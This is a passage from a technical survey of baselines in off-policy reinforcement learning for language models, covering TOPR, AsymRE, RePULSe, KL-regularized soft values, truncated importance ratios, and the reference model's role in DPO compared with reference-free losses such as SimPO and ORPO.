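Le Roux and colleagues also varied the baseline within TOPR. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline c, right answers have a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of −(1 + c), before the taper. If a share p of the data is correct, the effective share of correct examples is

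$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

They built one dataset of 50,000 solutions with 10% correct and another with 50% correct, then chose baselines that gave effective shares from 1% to 100%. With both datasets, GSM8K accuracy was highest at an effective share of about 10–20% and dropped markedly above 50%. The best share on MATH was about the same.

Setting c to the average reward always gives an effective share of exactly 50%. The best baselines were therefore well above the average:

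| Correct solutions in the data | Average reward | Baseline for a 20% effective share | Baseline for a 10% effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Baselines 0.4 to 0.8 above the mean worked best with the taper, which is the reverse of AsymRE's recommendation. Without the taper, a baseline at or above the mean made training collapse. So it seems that a model can learn safely from another policy's failures, as long as the loss stops pushing against them at full strength once the model no longer produces them.

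Part of the benefit may instead come from giving hard problems more weight. Le Roux and colleagues used one baseline for all prompts, and raising it gives more weight to wrong answers, most of which come from hard problems. They suggest that this helps the model generalize. A baseline set relative to each group's mean would not shift weight between problems in the same way.

Changing the data directly worked slightly better than changing the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues extended this to several rounds of training. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept only one correct solution, and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

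They also used TOPR to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether math solutions were correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, while the share of verdicts that a program couldn't read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If the accuracy figures count unreadable verdicts as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from how TOPR treats failures.

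### Later tests of AsymRE

Yao and colleagues tested AsymRE with a shift of 0.1 on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They found that it also worked when every batch was several steps old, whereas the delay in the original experiments came from periodic refreshes. In their off-policy runs, group-mean REINFORCE without any safeguard collapsed, as it had for Arnal and colleagues. Adding GRPO's clipping prevented the collapse, even without importance ratios. Off-policy training can therefore be stable with the group mean as the baseline if another part of the loss, such as clipping, prevents collapse.

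AsymRE's imitation term treats right and wrong responses alike. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, for instance, the group mean gives each a weight of zero, but a baseline 0.1 lower gives each a weight of +0.1, so the model trains to repeat its mistakes. Yao and colleagues instead multiply each response's weight by the exponential of its advantage. They show algebraically that this splits into a REINFORCE update and an imitation term that favors high-reward responses. On a larger set of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way earned higher rewards than one trained with GRPO, at a similar distance from the starting model.

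A less favorable result for AsymRE comes from Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math problems with responses that were 64 to 79 updates old. The table gives accuracy on two of their seven benchmarks and the average over all seven:

| Method | How it handles old data | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | Average of seven |
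|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | clips tokens by importance ratio | 19.1 | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| AsymRE | lowers the baseline | 17.3 | 87.8 | 47.2 |
| GSPO | clips whole responses | 20.7 | 88.2 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | caps the ratios but keeps every token | 34.3 | 87.3 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | adapts GRPO's clipping to old data | 34.8 | 87.6 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | also counts the lowest earlier ratio in the response | 38.2 | 88.3 | 58.3 |

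AsymRE nearly matched the best method on the easy problems in GSM8K but got less than half the best score on AIME 2024. GRPO did about as badly on AIME 2024 without an imitation term, so the cause of AsymRE's low score may not be that its imitation term holds the model close to an older and weaker policy.

Lei and colleagues allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, ten times the limit in the original AsymRE experiments, and had to adapt AsymRE to their setup. They also reported each method's best checkpoint, so the scores are little help in telling which methods collapsed later. Still, the three best methods all adjust how much the model learns from individual tokens and leave the baseline at the group mean, which suggests that shifting the baseline is not the most effective way to handle data this old.

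### When the samples are deliberately bad

A lower baseline makes sense when μ is a recent copy of the model, because imitating it does little harm, but a higher one makes sense when the samples are much worse than the model's current outputs. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) deliberately created the second case in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Ordinary training rarely samples a model's worst outputs once they have become uncommon, so it stops reducing their probability. Zhao and colleagues trained a second model to find these outputs, then added a loss to make the main model less likely to produce them.

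They first tried REINFORCE on the bad samples, with the samples' own average reward as the baseline. Suppose half of the samples have a reward of −8 and half have −4. The average is −6, so the −8 samples get a weight of −2 and the −4 samples get +2, and training reinforces the −4 samples. If the main model usually gets a reward of 1, this training makes the model much worse. In the experiments, the model quickly learned to give low-reward outputs, though not the very lowest.

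Raising the baseline helped. With a baseline of 1, the weights in the example become −9 and −5, so the update pushes down the probability of both kinds of output. By the decomposition above, raising the baseline from −6 to 1 subtracts 7 times the gradient of imitating the bad samples. Zhao and colleagues derive the same identity and concluded that the subtracted term accounted for most of the benefit. Their final method, RePULSe, therefore drops the rewards from this part of the loss and pushes down the probability of every bad sample with equal weight. In preliminary tests, setting the baseline to the main model's own average reward worked about as well.

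Arnal and colleagues' theory, under which a baseline this far above the samples' average should be disastrous, assumes that μ is fixed. Here, the target for the bad samples is proportional to the main model's current probability of producing them, so an output's share of the updates shrinks as it becomes less likely, much as it does under TOPR. The main model also continues to train on its own samples with ordinary RLOO, which keeps its average reward up.

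In a small test where DistilGPT2 generated two tokens after a single prompt, RePULSe made offensive words much less likely than RLOO or PPO did, with nearly the same average reward. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, it also gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad outputs. That comparison used a strong KL penalty, and RePULSe fell behind when the penalty was weaker and the other methods got twice as many updates.

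## Which baseline is correct under KL regularization or clipped importance ratios?

The choice of baseline can change which policy off-policy training ends at unless the importance ratios are exact, and trainers usually clip or truncate them. For training with a KL penalty, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, find a baseline that leads to the right policy.

### The soft value

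Suppose the goal is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Each response then has a *regularized reward*:

$$R_\beta(y) = R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

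Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that at this optimum, every response has the same regularized reward, V(x) = β log Z(x), called the *soft value* of the prompt. If one response had a higher regularized reward than another, the policy could do better by shifting probability toward it. This would raise its log-ratio, and so lower its regularized reward, until the two rewards were equal.

The earlier example from Yao and colleagues had rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, which μ samples with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. There, using the mean reward as the baseline led to a policy that always gave the second-best response. If μ is also the reference model and β = 0.1, the optimum is:

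| Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | β × log-ratio | Regularized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.00008 | −0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.448 | −0.029 | 0.829 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.552 | +0.171 | 0.829 |

With a baseline of 0.829, every advantage is zero at the optimum, so the expected update is zero whichever policy generated the samples. This number doesn't have to be computed in advance, because at the optimum every regularized reward equals the soft value, and so does the mean of these rewards over any group of responses to the prompt.

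| Baseline subtracted from the regularized reward | Value when π = μ | Value at the optimum | Every response's advantage at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward without the KL term | 0.58 | 0.58 | +0.249 |
| Mean regularized reward | 0.58 | 0.829 | 0 |
| Soft value | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0 |

At the optimum, the baseline in the first row gives every response the same positive advantage. Training then imitates μ and moves away from the optimum. A mean over the whole batch has a similar problem because different prompts have different soft values. Neither problem would arise on-policy, where the scores average to zero.

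The original GRPO keeps its KL term outside the advantage and subtracts the mean of the unregularized rewards, so this result doesn't cover it.

### Which updates leave the optimum in place

Cao and colleagues call an update *consistent* if its expected value is zero at the optimal policy. They consider updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,(R_\beta(y)-b(x))\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

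where ω can be any weight on the whole response. They prove that a consistent update must satisfy one of two conditions at the optimum. Either ω equals the full-sequence importance ratio, up to a constant factor for each prompt, or b equals the soft value.

At the optimum, every response has the same advantage, V − b. If b = V, the update is zero for any ω. Otherwise, the update is zero only if the weighted scores average to zero. If the policy can set the probability of each token after each prefix separately, this happens only when μ(y)ω(y) is proportional to π*(y), which makes ω proportional to the importance ratio.

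Without a KL term, the advantages generally can't all be zero, so the correction has to come from the importance ratio. The earlier example trained on a fixed μ with no ratios and a baseline of 0, and still reached a policy that was always correct, because its constant weight of 1 happened to be proportional to the ratios that mattered. That policy gave μ's correct answers in their original proportions, so each had a ratio of 2. The wrong answer had an advantage of zero, so its weight didn't matter. With graded rewards and a single best response, a constant weight can no longer replace the ratio.

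Consistency means that the expected update doesn't move the policy away from the optimum, but training may still fail to reach it. The KL result also requires that the model's tokens fully determine what happens next. This is true when a model simply writes an answer, but not when an agent's search tool returns varying results. The regularized rewards are then equal only on average over those results, so individual advantages don't vanish.

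### Minimizing the variance of regularized rewards

Subtracting the group mean of the regularized rewards is also equivalent to gradient descent on a simple loss, the variance of R_β among μ's responses to the same prompt. (This is a variance of rewards, not of the gradient.) The gradient of R_β is −β times the score, and the mean's own gradient drops out because deviations from a mean average to zero. Therefore

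$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}_\mu(R_\beta) = -2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R_\beta - \bar R_\beta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The loss is zero when all the regularized rewards are equal. If μ can produce every response that the reference model can, only the optimal policy achieves this.

Yao and colleagues reach the same loss by comparing pairs of responses and penalizing the squared difference between their regularized rewards. They use a copy of the model from just before the update as the reference. All the log-ratios are zero at that point, so the first gradient step is ordinary group-mean REINFORCE, up to a constant factor. The KL term starts to matter only if the model takes more steps before the reference changes.

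Cao and colleagues bound how far the policy that minimizes this loss on data from n prompts falls short of the optimum. The bound is proportional to √((1 + C)/n), where C measures how poorly the data cover the policies that the model could represent. The bound requires only two responses per prompt, but it assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that the log-ratios are bounded. It also applies to the exact minimizer, which training may not find. C is hard to keep small because the data must cover bad policies as well as good ones.

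The size of β matters too. *Stable Asynchrony* subtracted a KL penalty with β = 0.001 from the reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using truncated ratios and responses up to 12 updates old. Training still collapsed, and its best accuracy was lower than without the penalty. With rewards of 1 and 0 and this β, the log-ratios of right and wrong answers differ by 1,000 at the optimum. The advantages therefore stay large unless the model has moved extremely far from the reference, so the penalty would be expected to do little to prevent collapse.

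### A lower baseline as pessimism

The variance loss does not constrain the total probability of responses missing from the data. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, the data contain only A and B, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the loss is zero for any policy that makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B. One such policy gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90%, even though the data contain no reward for C.

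Lowering the baseline by δ, as AsymRE does, adds a small amount of imitation of μ, which in this example raises the probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C. Cao and colleagues interpret this as *pessimism*, a standard principle for learning from a fixed dataset, which is to assume the worst where data are scarce. Under some technical conditions, they show that the shifted update optimizes the policy for the least favorable reward function, with a penalty on reward functions that fit the data badly.

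This leads to a guarantee with a weaker coverage requirement. The trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The shift used in the proof is

$$\delta = \frac{G-1}{2G\sqrt{n}}$$

for n prompts with G responses each. With 10,000 prompts and groups of eight, δ is about 0.004. A shift of 0.1, the size that worked for Arnal and colleagues, would correspond to only 19 prompts. That doesn't make 0.1 too large, because their experiments had no KL term and periodically refreshed μ, and the constant in the formula isn't tuned. A more useful prediction is that the best shift should shrink as the dataset grows.

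The proof also assumes that if the model can represent two policies, it can represent any weighted geometric average of them. A neural network of fixed size generally doesn't satisfy this exactly.

### Estimating the soft value from the group

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, estimate the soft value explicitly. Their method, OAPL, penalizes divergence from the older copy of the model that generated the data, so μ is also the reference. The group's rewards then give a direct estimate of the soft value:

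$$\hat V(x) = \beta \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{R_i/\beta}\right)$$

OAPL trains the model by minimizing the squared difference between β log(π/μ) and R − V̂. The estimate V̂ acts as a baseline in the gradient of this loss.

The estimate approaches the mean reward when β is large and the highest reward when β is small. If one of eight responses earns 1 and the others earn 0:

| β | Estimated soft value |
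|---|---|
| Very large | 0.125 (the mean) |
| 5 | 0.136 |
| 1 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 | 0.792 |
| 0.01 | 0.979 |

When μ is the reference, the mean regularized reward equals the mean reward plus β KL(μ‖π). It therefore starts at the mean reward and rises to the soft value as the policy approaches the optimum. V̂ estimates the soft value from the start.

This makes V̂ unreliable at small β. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, the true soft value at β = 0.1 is 0.70, but 66% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, so V̂ is 0 for those groups.

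Ritter and colleagues use one value of β to estimate the baseline V̂ and another in the regression. For math, they searched over 1 and 5 for the estimate and over 0.01 and 0.001 for the regression. If one response in eight is right, V̂ is therefore at most 0.195, while the soft value computed with the regression's β is at least 0.979. So the baseline in these experiments was usually closer to the mean reward than to the theoretically correct value. Once the policy has moved far enough for the mean regularized reward to exceed V̂, the loss also trains the policy to imitate μ, which may contribute to OAPL's stability.

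The math experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with OAPL and with GRPO. OAPL used data from a copy of the model that was refreshed every 50 updates, while GRPO used importance ratios and data at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on three sets of competition problems at Pass@1, Pass@5 and Pass@10, based on the average of the best result from each of three runs. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL training also remained stable when the copy was refreshed only every 100 updates.

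A second experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two rounds to write code. The first round included about 400 updates on data from a single copy of the model. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO, and needed about 200,000 training responses compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

These results show that training can work well on old data without importance ratios, but they don't show that V̂ is a better baseline than the group mean. OAPL also differs from GRPO in its loss, its KL term and how often it refreshes the data. Regression methods such as AGRO, REBEL and the one used for Kimi K2 would be a closer comparison. According to Ritter and colleagues, these methods use group-relative baselines. Yao and colleagues explain that an earlier Kimi method gets such a baseline by replacing the soft value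 with the mean reward, which is a good approximation when β is large.

### Truncated ratios and constant shifts in the reward

A constant baseline does not bias the gradient when the importance ratios are exact, because the ratios turn an average over μ's samples into an average over π's, and the scores average to zero under π. With truncated ratios, the weighted scores generally no longer average to zero, so a constant baseline can bias the gradient.

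Suppose the current policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while μ gives each with probability 0.5. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and truncating them at 1.2 lowers the first to 1.2. Let A earn 1 + c and B earn c, so that A is better by 1 whatever c is. With the difference between the logits as the parameter, the scores are 0.2 and −0.8, and the expected gradient is

$$0.5 \times 1.2 \times (1+c) \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.4 \times c \times 0.8 \;=\; 0.12 - 0.04c$$

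Without truncation, the first ratio is 1.6 and the gradient is 0.16 for every c. With truncation, the gradient reaches zero at c = 3 and reverses for larger c. For example, if A earns 5 and B earns 4, training makes the better answer less likely. Subtracting a baseline b has the same effect as setting c = −b, so an offset in the reward model's scores can cause this reversal if no baseline removes it.

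The gradient depends on c because the weighted scores average −0.04 instead of zero. For truncation at a limit C, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(\rho, C)\,s\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\max(\rho - C,\, 0)\,s\big]$$

where ρ is the importance ratio and s is the score. The right-hand side is a push away from responses that the current policy favors much more than μ did. A positive constant in the reward strengthens this push.

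### Centering the reward or the score

Han and Hu propose using the covariance between the reward and the weighted score instead:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R, \tilde s) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,\tilde s] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde s], \qquad \tilde s = f(\rho)\,s$$

where f is the truncation, clipping or masking rule. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a covariance. In the example, the mean reward is 0.5 + c, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.04c + 0.04(0.5 + c) = 0.14. The remedy removes the dependence on c, but it doesn't restore the exact gradient of 0.16, because the ratio on A is still too small. With exact ratios, the covariance equals the policy gradient.

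If each response has one ratio for the whole sequence, the leave-one-out baseline gives an unbiased estimate of this covariance. The baseline is independent of the response and its expected value is the mean reward, so subtracting it produces the second term of the formula. The group mean gives the same estimate times (G − 1)/G. A mean over the whole batch generally gives a biased estimate, because it leaves an extra term on prompts that are easier or harder than average.

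*Score centering* subtracts the average weighted score from each weighted score and doesn't change the reward. In the example, the weighted scores are 0.24 and −0.32, and subtracting their average of −0.04 gives 0.28 and −0.28. The expected gradient is then 0.14 for any c and any constant baseline. For whole responses, calculating the average would mean summing over every possible response. This is unnecessary with a group-mean baseline, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and subtracting the same vector from every score therefore doesn't change the gradient estimate.

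### Why per-token ratios are different

When each token has its own ratio, the average weighted score depends on the prefix, so it differs between responses. This average can then be correlated with the reward, and subtracting a mean reward doesn't remove the correlation.

Suppose a response begins with X or Y, each with probability 0.5 under both policies. A response that begins with Y ends there. After X, the model chooses A or B with the same probabilities as before, 0.8 and 0.2 under π and 0.5 each under μ. Responses that begin with X earn a reward of 1 and those that begin with Y earn 0, so the choice between A and B does not affect the reward.

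The correct update to that choice is zero. But with truncation at 1.2 and the leave-one-out mean, half of the responses begin with X, their average advantage is +0.5, and their average weighted score for the second token is −0.04. The expected update is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.01, which pushes the policy toward B. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change this number, because the group mean cancels it. The error comes from the difference in reward between the two prefixes.

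In Han and Hu's general formula, the error is the covariance between the reward and the sum of the average weighted scores along the response. This covariance is zero for exact ratios but usually nonzero for truncated ones.

Score centering removes the error by subtracting each prefix's average, −0.04 after X, before multiplying by the advantage. This average is a sum over the vocabulary, which is practical to compute but requires the probability of every possible next token under both policies, whereas an importance ratio requires only the probability of the sampled token. An accurate value network would also remove the error in this example, because it would predict a reward of 1 after X, so the second token's advantage would average zero.

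Han and Hu conclude that the group mean is enough for whole-sequence ratios, while truncated per-token ratios also need score centering. This conclusion depends partly on how they define the target. In the last example, truncating whole-sequence ratios gives the same update of −0.01, but they count it as correct because their sequence-level target is the covariance itself. The group mean therefore removes the effect of constant shifts in whole-sequence methods, but not every distortion that truncation causes.

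With score centering, any constant baseline gives the same expected update, so its value affects only the variance, as in on-policy training. This makes centering most useful for methods that sample one response per prompt and can't use a group mean. Han and Hu show that centering with a constant baseline has lower variance than using the group mean if the baseline is close enough to the optimum, but can have much higher variance if the baseline is far off. They expect the optimum to be above the mean reward when longer responses tend to receive higher rewards.

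Their analysis covers rules that depend only on the ratio, but the clipping rule in PPO and GRPO also depends on the sign of the advantage, and therefore on the baseline.

### How much truncation matters in practice

Some experiments with truncated ratios use a baseline whose derivation assumes exact ones. *Stable Asynchrony* derives the baseline that minimizes gradient variance for importance-weighted samples:

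$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\|s_i\|^2}$$

This derivation assumes that a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The experiments, however, truncate whole-sequence ratios at 8, so a baseline that differs from the mean reward can change the expected gradient. With responses up to 10 updates old, adding this baseline to truncated importance sampling made training more stable and improved accuracy on MATH-500. Lower variance is a plausible cause, but the changed gradient may also have contributed.

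In the GSM8K experiments of Yao and colleagues, clipping prevented collapse even without importance ratios, and adding the ratios made almost no difference to performance. Greatly widening the clipping range sped up training without making it less stable, except when all the data came from the starting model. At least in this setting, limiting how much the model changed mattered more than weighting its samples correctly.

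Putting the KL term inside the advantage would also stop truncation of the importance ratios from moving the optimum. If the baseline is the mean regularized reward, every advantage is zero at the KL-regularized optimum, so the update there is zero whether the truncated ratios apply to tokens or whole responses. Away from the optimum, truncation can still change the direction of the update.

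## What does the reference model do inside the DPO loss?

The soft value V(x) is the right baseline for KL-regularized training, but computing it exactly requires summing over every possible response. DPO avoids this by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which have the same soft value, so it cancels. The reference model then contributes only one number per pair, which affects how large the pair's gradient is and how soon it shrinks, but not its direction.

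### How the soft value cancels

At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, every response has a regularized reward of V(x). Its ordinary reward is therefore

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + V(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so V(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy being trained and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss.

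The rejected response thus does the work of a baseline. A loss that looked at y_w alone would need an estimate of V(x) to judge whether the response's implied reward was high or low. DPO subtracts the implied reward of y_l instead, which is off by the same unknown constant. RLOO with two responses per prompt works similarly, since each response's reward is the other's baseline. (The analogy isn't exact, because DPO also differentiates the term it subtracts, and that derivative is what pushes y_l down.)

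### Two gaps and one weight

Let D be the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let D_ref be the same gap under the reference model. The loss for the pair is −log σ(β(D − D_ref)), and a gradient descent step on it follows

$$-\nabla L = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(D - D_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

D_ref is constant for each pair, so it affects the gradient only through the weight σ(−β(D − D_ref)). A program could compute every D_ref before training and then unload the reference model. *SimPO* (2024), which introduces a loss without a reference model, acknowledges that DPO could match its memory use this way but says this isn't the standard implementation.

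The weight itself clearly matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without it could make the model degenerate.

DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(β(D_ref − D)), where D is the model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and D_ref is the same difference under the reference model. If the starting model is also the reference, D equals D_ref, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If D_ref is 0 instead and β = 0.1, a pair with D = −20 starts with a weight of 0.88, and a pair with D = +20 starts with 0.12.

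| | Pair starting at D = −20 | Pair starting at D = +20 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight, starting model as reference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Initial weight, D_ref = 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Weight after D rises by 20, starting model as reference | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Weight after D rises by 20, D_ref = 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Best D if 75% of raters prefer y_w, starting model as reference | −9 | +31 |
| Best D if 75% of raters prefer y_w, D_ref = 0 | +11 | +11 |

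The last two rows apply when raters disagree. If a fraction p of them prefers y_w, the average update multiplies the bracket above by

$$\beta\big[\,p - \sigma(\beta(D - D_{\text{ref}}))\,\big]$$

This is the observed share of raters minus the share that the model predicts. It reaches zero at

$$D = D_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same optimum, where the model's gap equals the reference model's gap plus an amount that depends on the raters and on β.

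With mixed labels, the reference model can determine the direction of the average update. For the pair starting at D = +20, using the starting model as the reference makes the factor inside the brackets 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25, so training widens the gap. With D_ref = 0, the factor is 0.75 − 0.88 = −0.13, so training narrows it. Each labeled comparison still pushes toward the response its rater chose, but with D_ref = 0, the minority's comparisons have much larger weights than the majority's.

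Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed p is 1 and the best D is infinite whatever D_ref is. The reference model then affects only how quickly each pair's weight shrinks, and the trained policy depends on when training stops.

### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, criticize how DPO behaves when D_ref is negative, meaning that the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. In the first column of the table, the weight is already down to 0.12 when D reaches 0, where the policy has only just stopped favoring the rejected response. They call this early drop "premature satisfaction".

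Chen and colleagues show that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(−βD_ref), where D_ref is the reference model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Training starts from a loss of 0.69, but with β = 0.1, a pair with D_ref = −20 needs a loss below 0.13, and one with D_ref = −50 needs a loss below 0.007. They trained Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of human preferences and found that, when validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings it initially got wrong.

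It is less clear that a wrong ranking is a problem. A model that generates text doesn't choose between two fixed responses. D also depends heavily on the lengths of the responses, because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that preferred responses tend to be longer, which pushes D below zero for reasons largely unrelated to quality.

They also multiplied D_ref by factors from 0 to 2 and trained a Pythia 2.8B model with each, keeping the other hyperparameters at the values that worked best for ordinary DPO. As long as a model stayed near the reference, better rankings came with a higher win rate (the share of its responses that a judge preferred). Farther away, rankings kept improving while the win rate fell. So a loss that ranks more pairs correctly doesn't necessarily produce a better model.

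### What removing the reference model does to length

Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1 and the two responses have 300 and 200 tokens. Let D be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and D_ref the same difference under the reference model. If the longer response is preferred, D is −100, and with β = 0.1 and no reference model, the pair's weight in the gradient is almost exactly 1. If the shorter one is preferred, the weight is about 0.00005. The model would therefore learn almost entirely from pairs in which the longer response was preferred. With the starting model as reference, both weights start at 0.5 because D_ref equals D at the start of training, so the effect of length cancels.

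Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the most direct test of the reference model's role. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 response pairs scored by GPT-4, and deleted the reference term without replacing it. They tuned β separately for each loss and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4's own and adjusts the score for length.

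| Loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Pairs ranked correctly | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| DPO without the reference term | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |

The model trained without the reference term ranked more pairs correctly than the DPO model, but its responses were twice as long and scored lower. Its best β was 10,000 times as large as DPO's. At β = 100, the weight on a pair's gradient is practically 1 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly and practically 0 if it ranks the pair correctly, so the policy learns almost entirely from pairs it still ranks wrongly.

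### Reference-free losses with other safeguards

The better-known reference-free losses don't simply delete the term. SimPO uses

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |y| is a response's length and γ is a fixed margin. It therefore compares average log-probabilities per token, and γ/β takes the place of D_ref as a constant for all pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) compares the odds of the two responses, π/(1 − π), and in its original form adds a supervised loss on the preferred one.

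*SimPO* reports consistently better results than earlier methods, including DPO. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO also beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. But they tried only two values of β for DPO, 0.1 and 0.01.

Tuning β over only two values can leave DPO well short of its best. With the Mistral model, Liu and colleagues got scores of 14.03 at β = 0.1, 16.25 at 0.01 and 12.36 at 0.005. A 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model did best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. ORPO's published score in a comparable setting was 14.7, which is higher than DPO's score at the common default of β = 0.1 but lower than its score at 0.01. The claim that DPO outperforms ORPO once β is tuned rests on this comparison, although Liu and colleagues did not retune ORPO.

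In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned losses with and without a reference model, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They also gave ORPO a β, which it normally lacks, and moved its supervised loss into a separate stage before preference training. In an earlier test without the new β, the separate stage raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.8 to 24.1, compared with 23.4 for DPO. After full tuning, the reference-free losses did about as well as DPO.

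*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tuned DPO over seven values of β from 0.005 to 1, and SimPO over β and γ, with mixed results. Arena-Hard, in the table below, is a set of harder prompts, and a language model again judges the responses.

| Experiment | Model | Test | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
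| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Summarization | 91.2 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 10.5 | 13.1 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.8 | 34.7 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.3 | 33.8 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 52.2 | 51.7 | – |

SimPO clearly beat DPO on the two Base models, which trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs. DPO was slightly ahead on the Instruct models, which trained on pairs of their own responses. Pan and colleagues point out that the responses in those pairs are closer in length. The difference averages 22% to 30% of the longer response, compared with 47% in UltraFeedback, so length normalization has less to correct. This suggests that SimPO's advantage comes from the normalization rather than from removing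 the reference model. In addition, DPO's best β for both Base models was 0.005, the lowest value in the search, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

The claim that the reference model is unnecessary and the claim that reference-free losses perform worse even after tuning are therefore about different losses. Removing only the reference term does harm, even with a tuned β. Reference-free losses that also normalize for length can match or beat DPO. A comparison of length-normalized losses with and without a reference model is missing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a length-normalized DPO that keeps the reference model and reportedly gives better and less wordy responses, so the normalization seems useful in either case.

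Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the choice between a reference model and odds mattered less than whether a loss compares the two responses. Losses that handle each response separately did worse on the 8-billion-parameter model. Three of these use a reference model and scored between 15.1 and 17.3 on Arena-Hard, below both SimPO and ORPO. Their explanation is that a comparison is unaffected by any shift that raises or lowers both responses' scores together, whereas a separate loss uses some of the model's capacity on such shifts. If that is right, the rejected response contributes more as a baseline than the reference model does.

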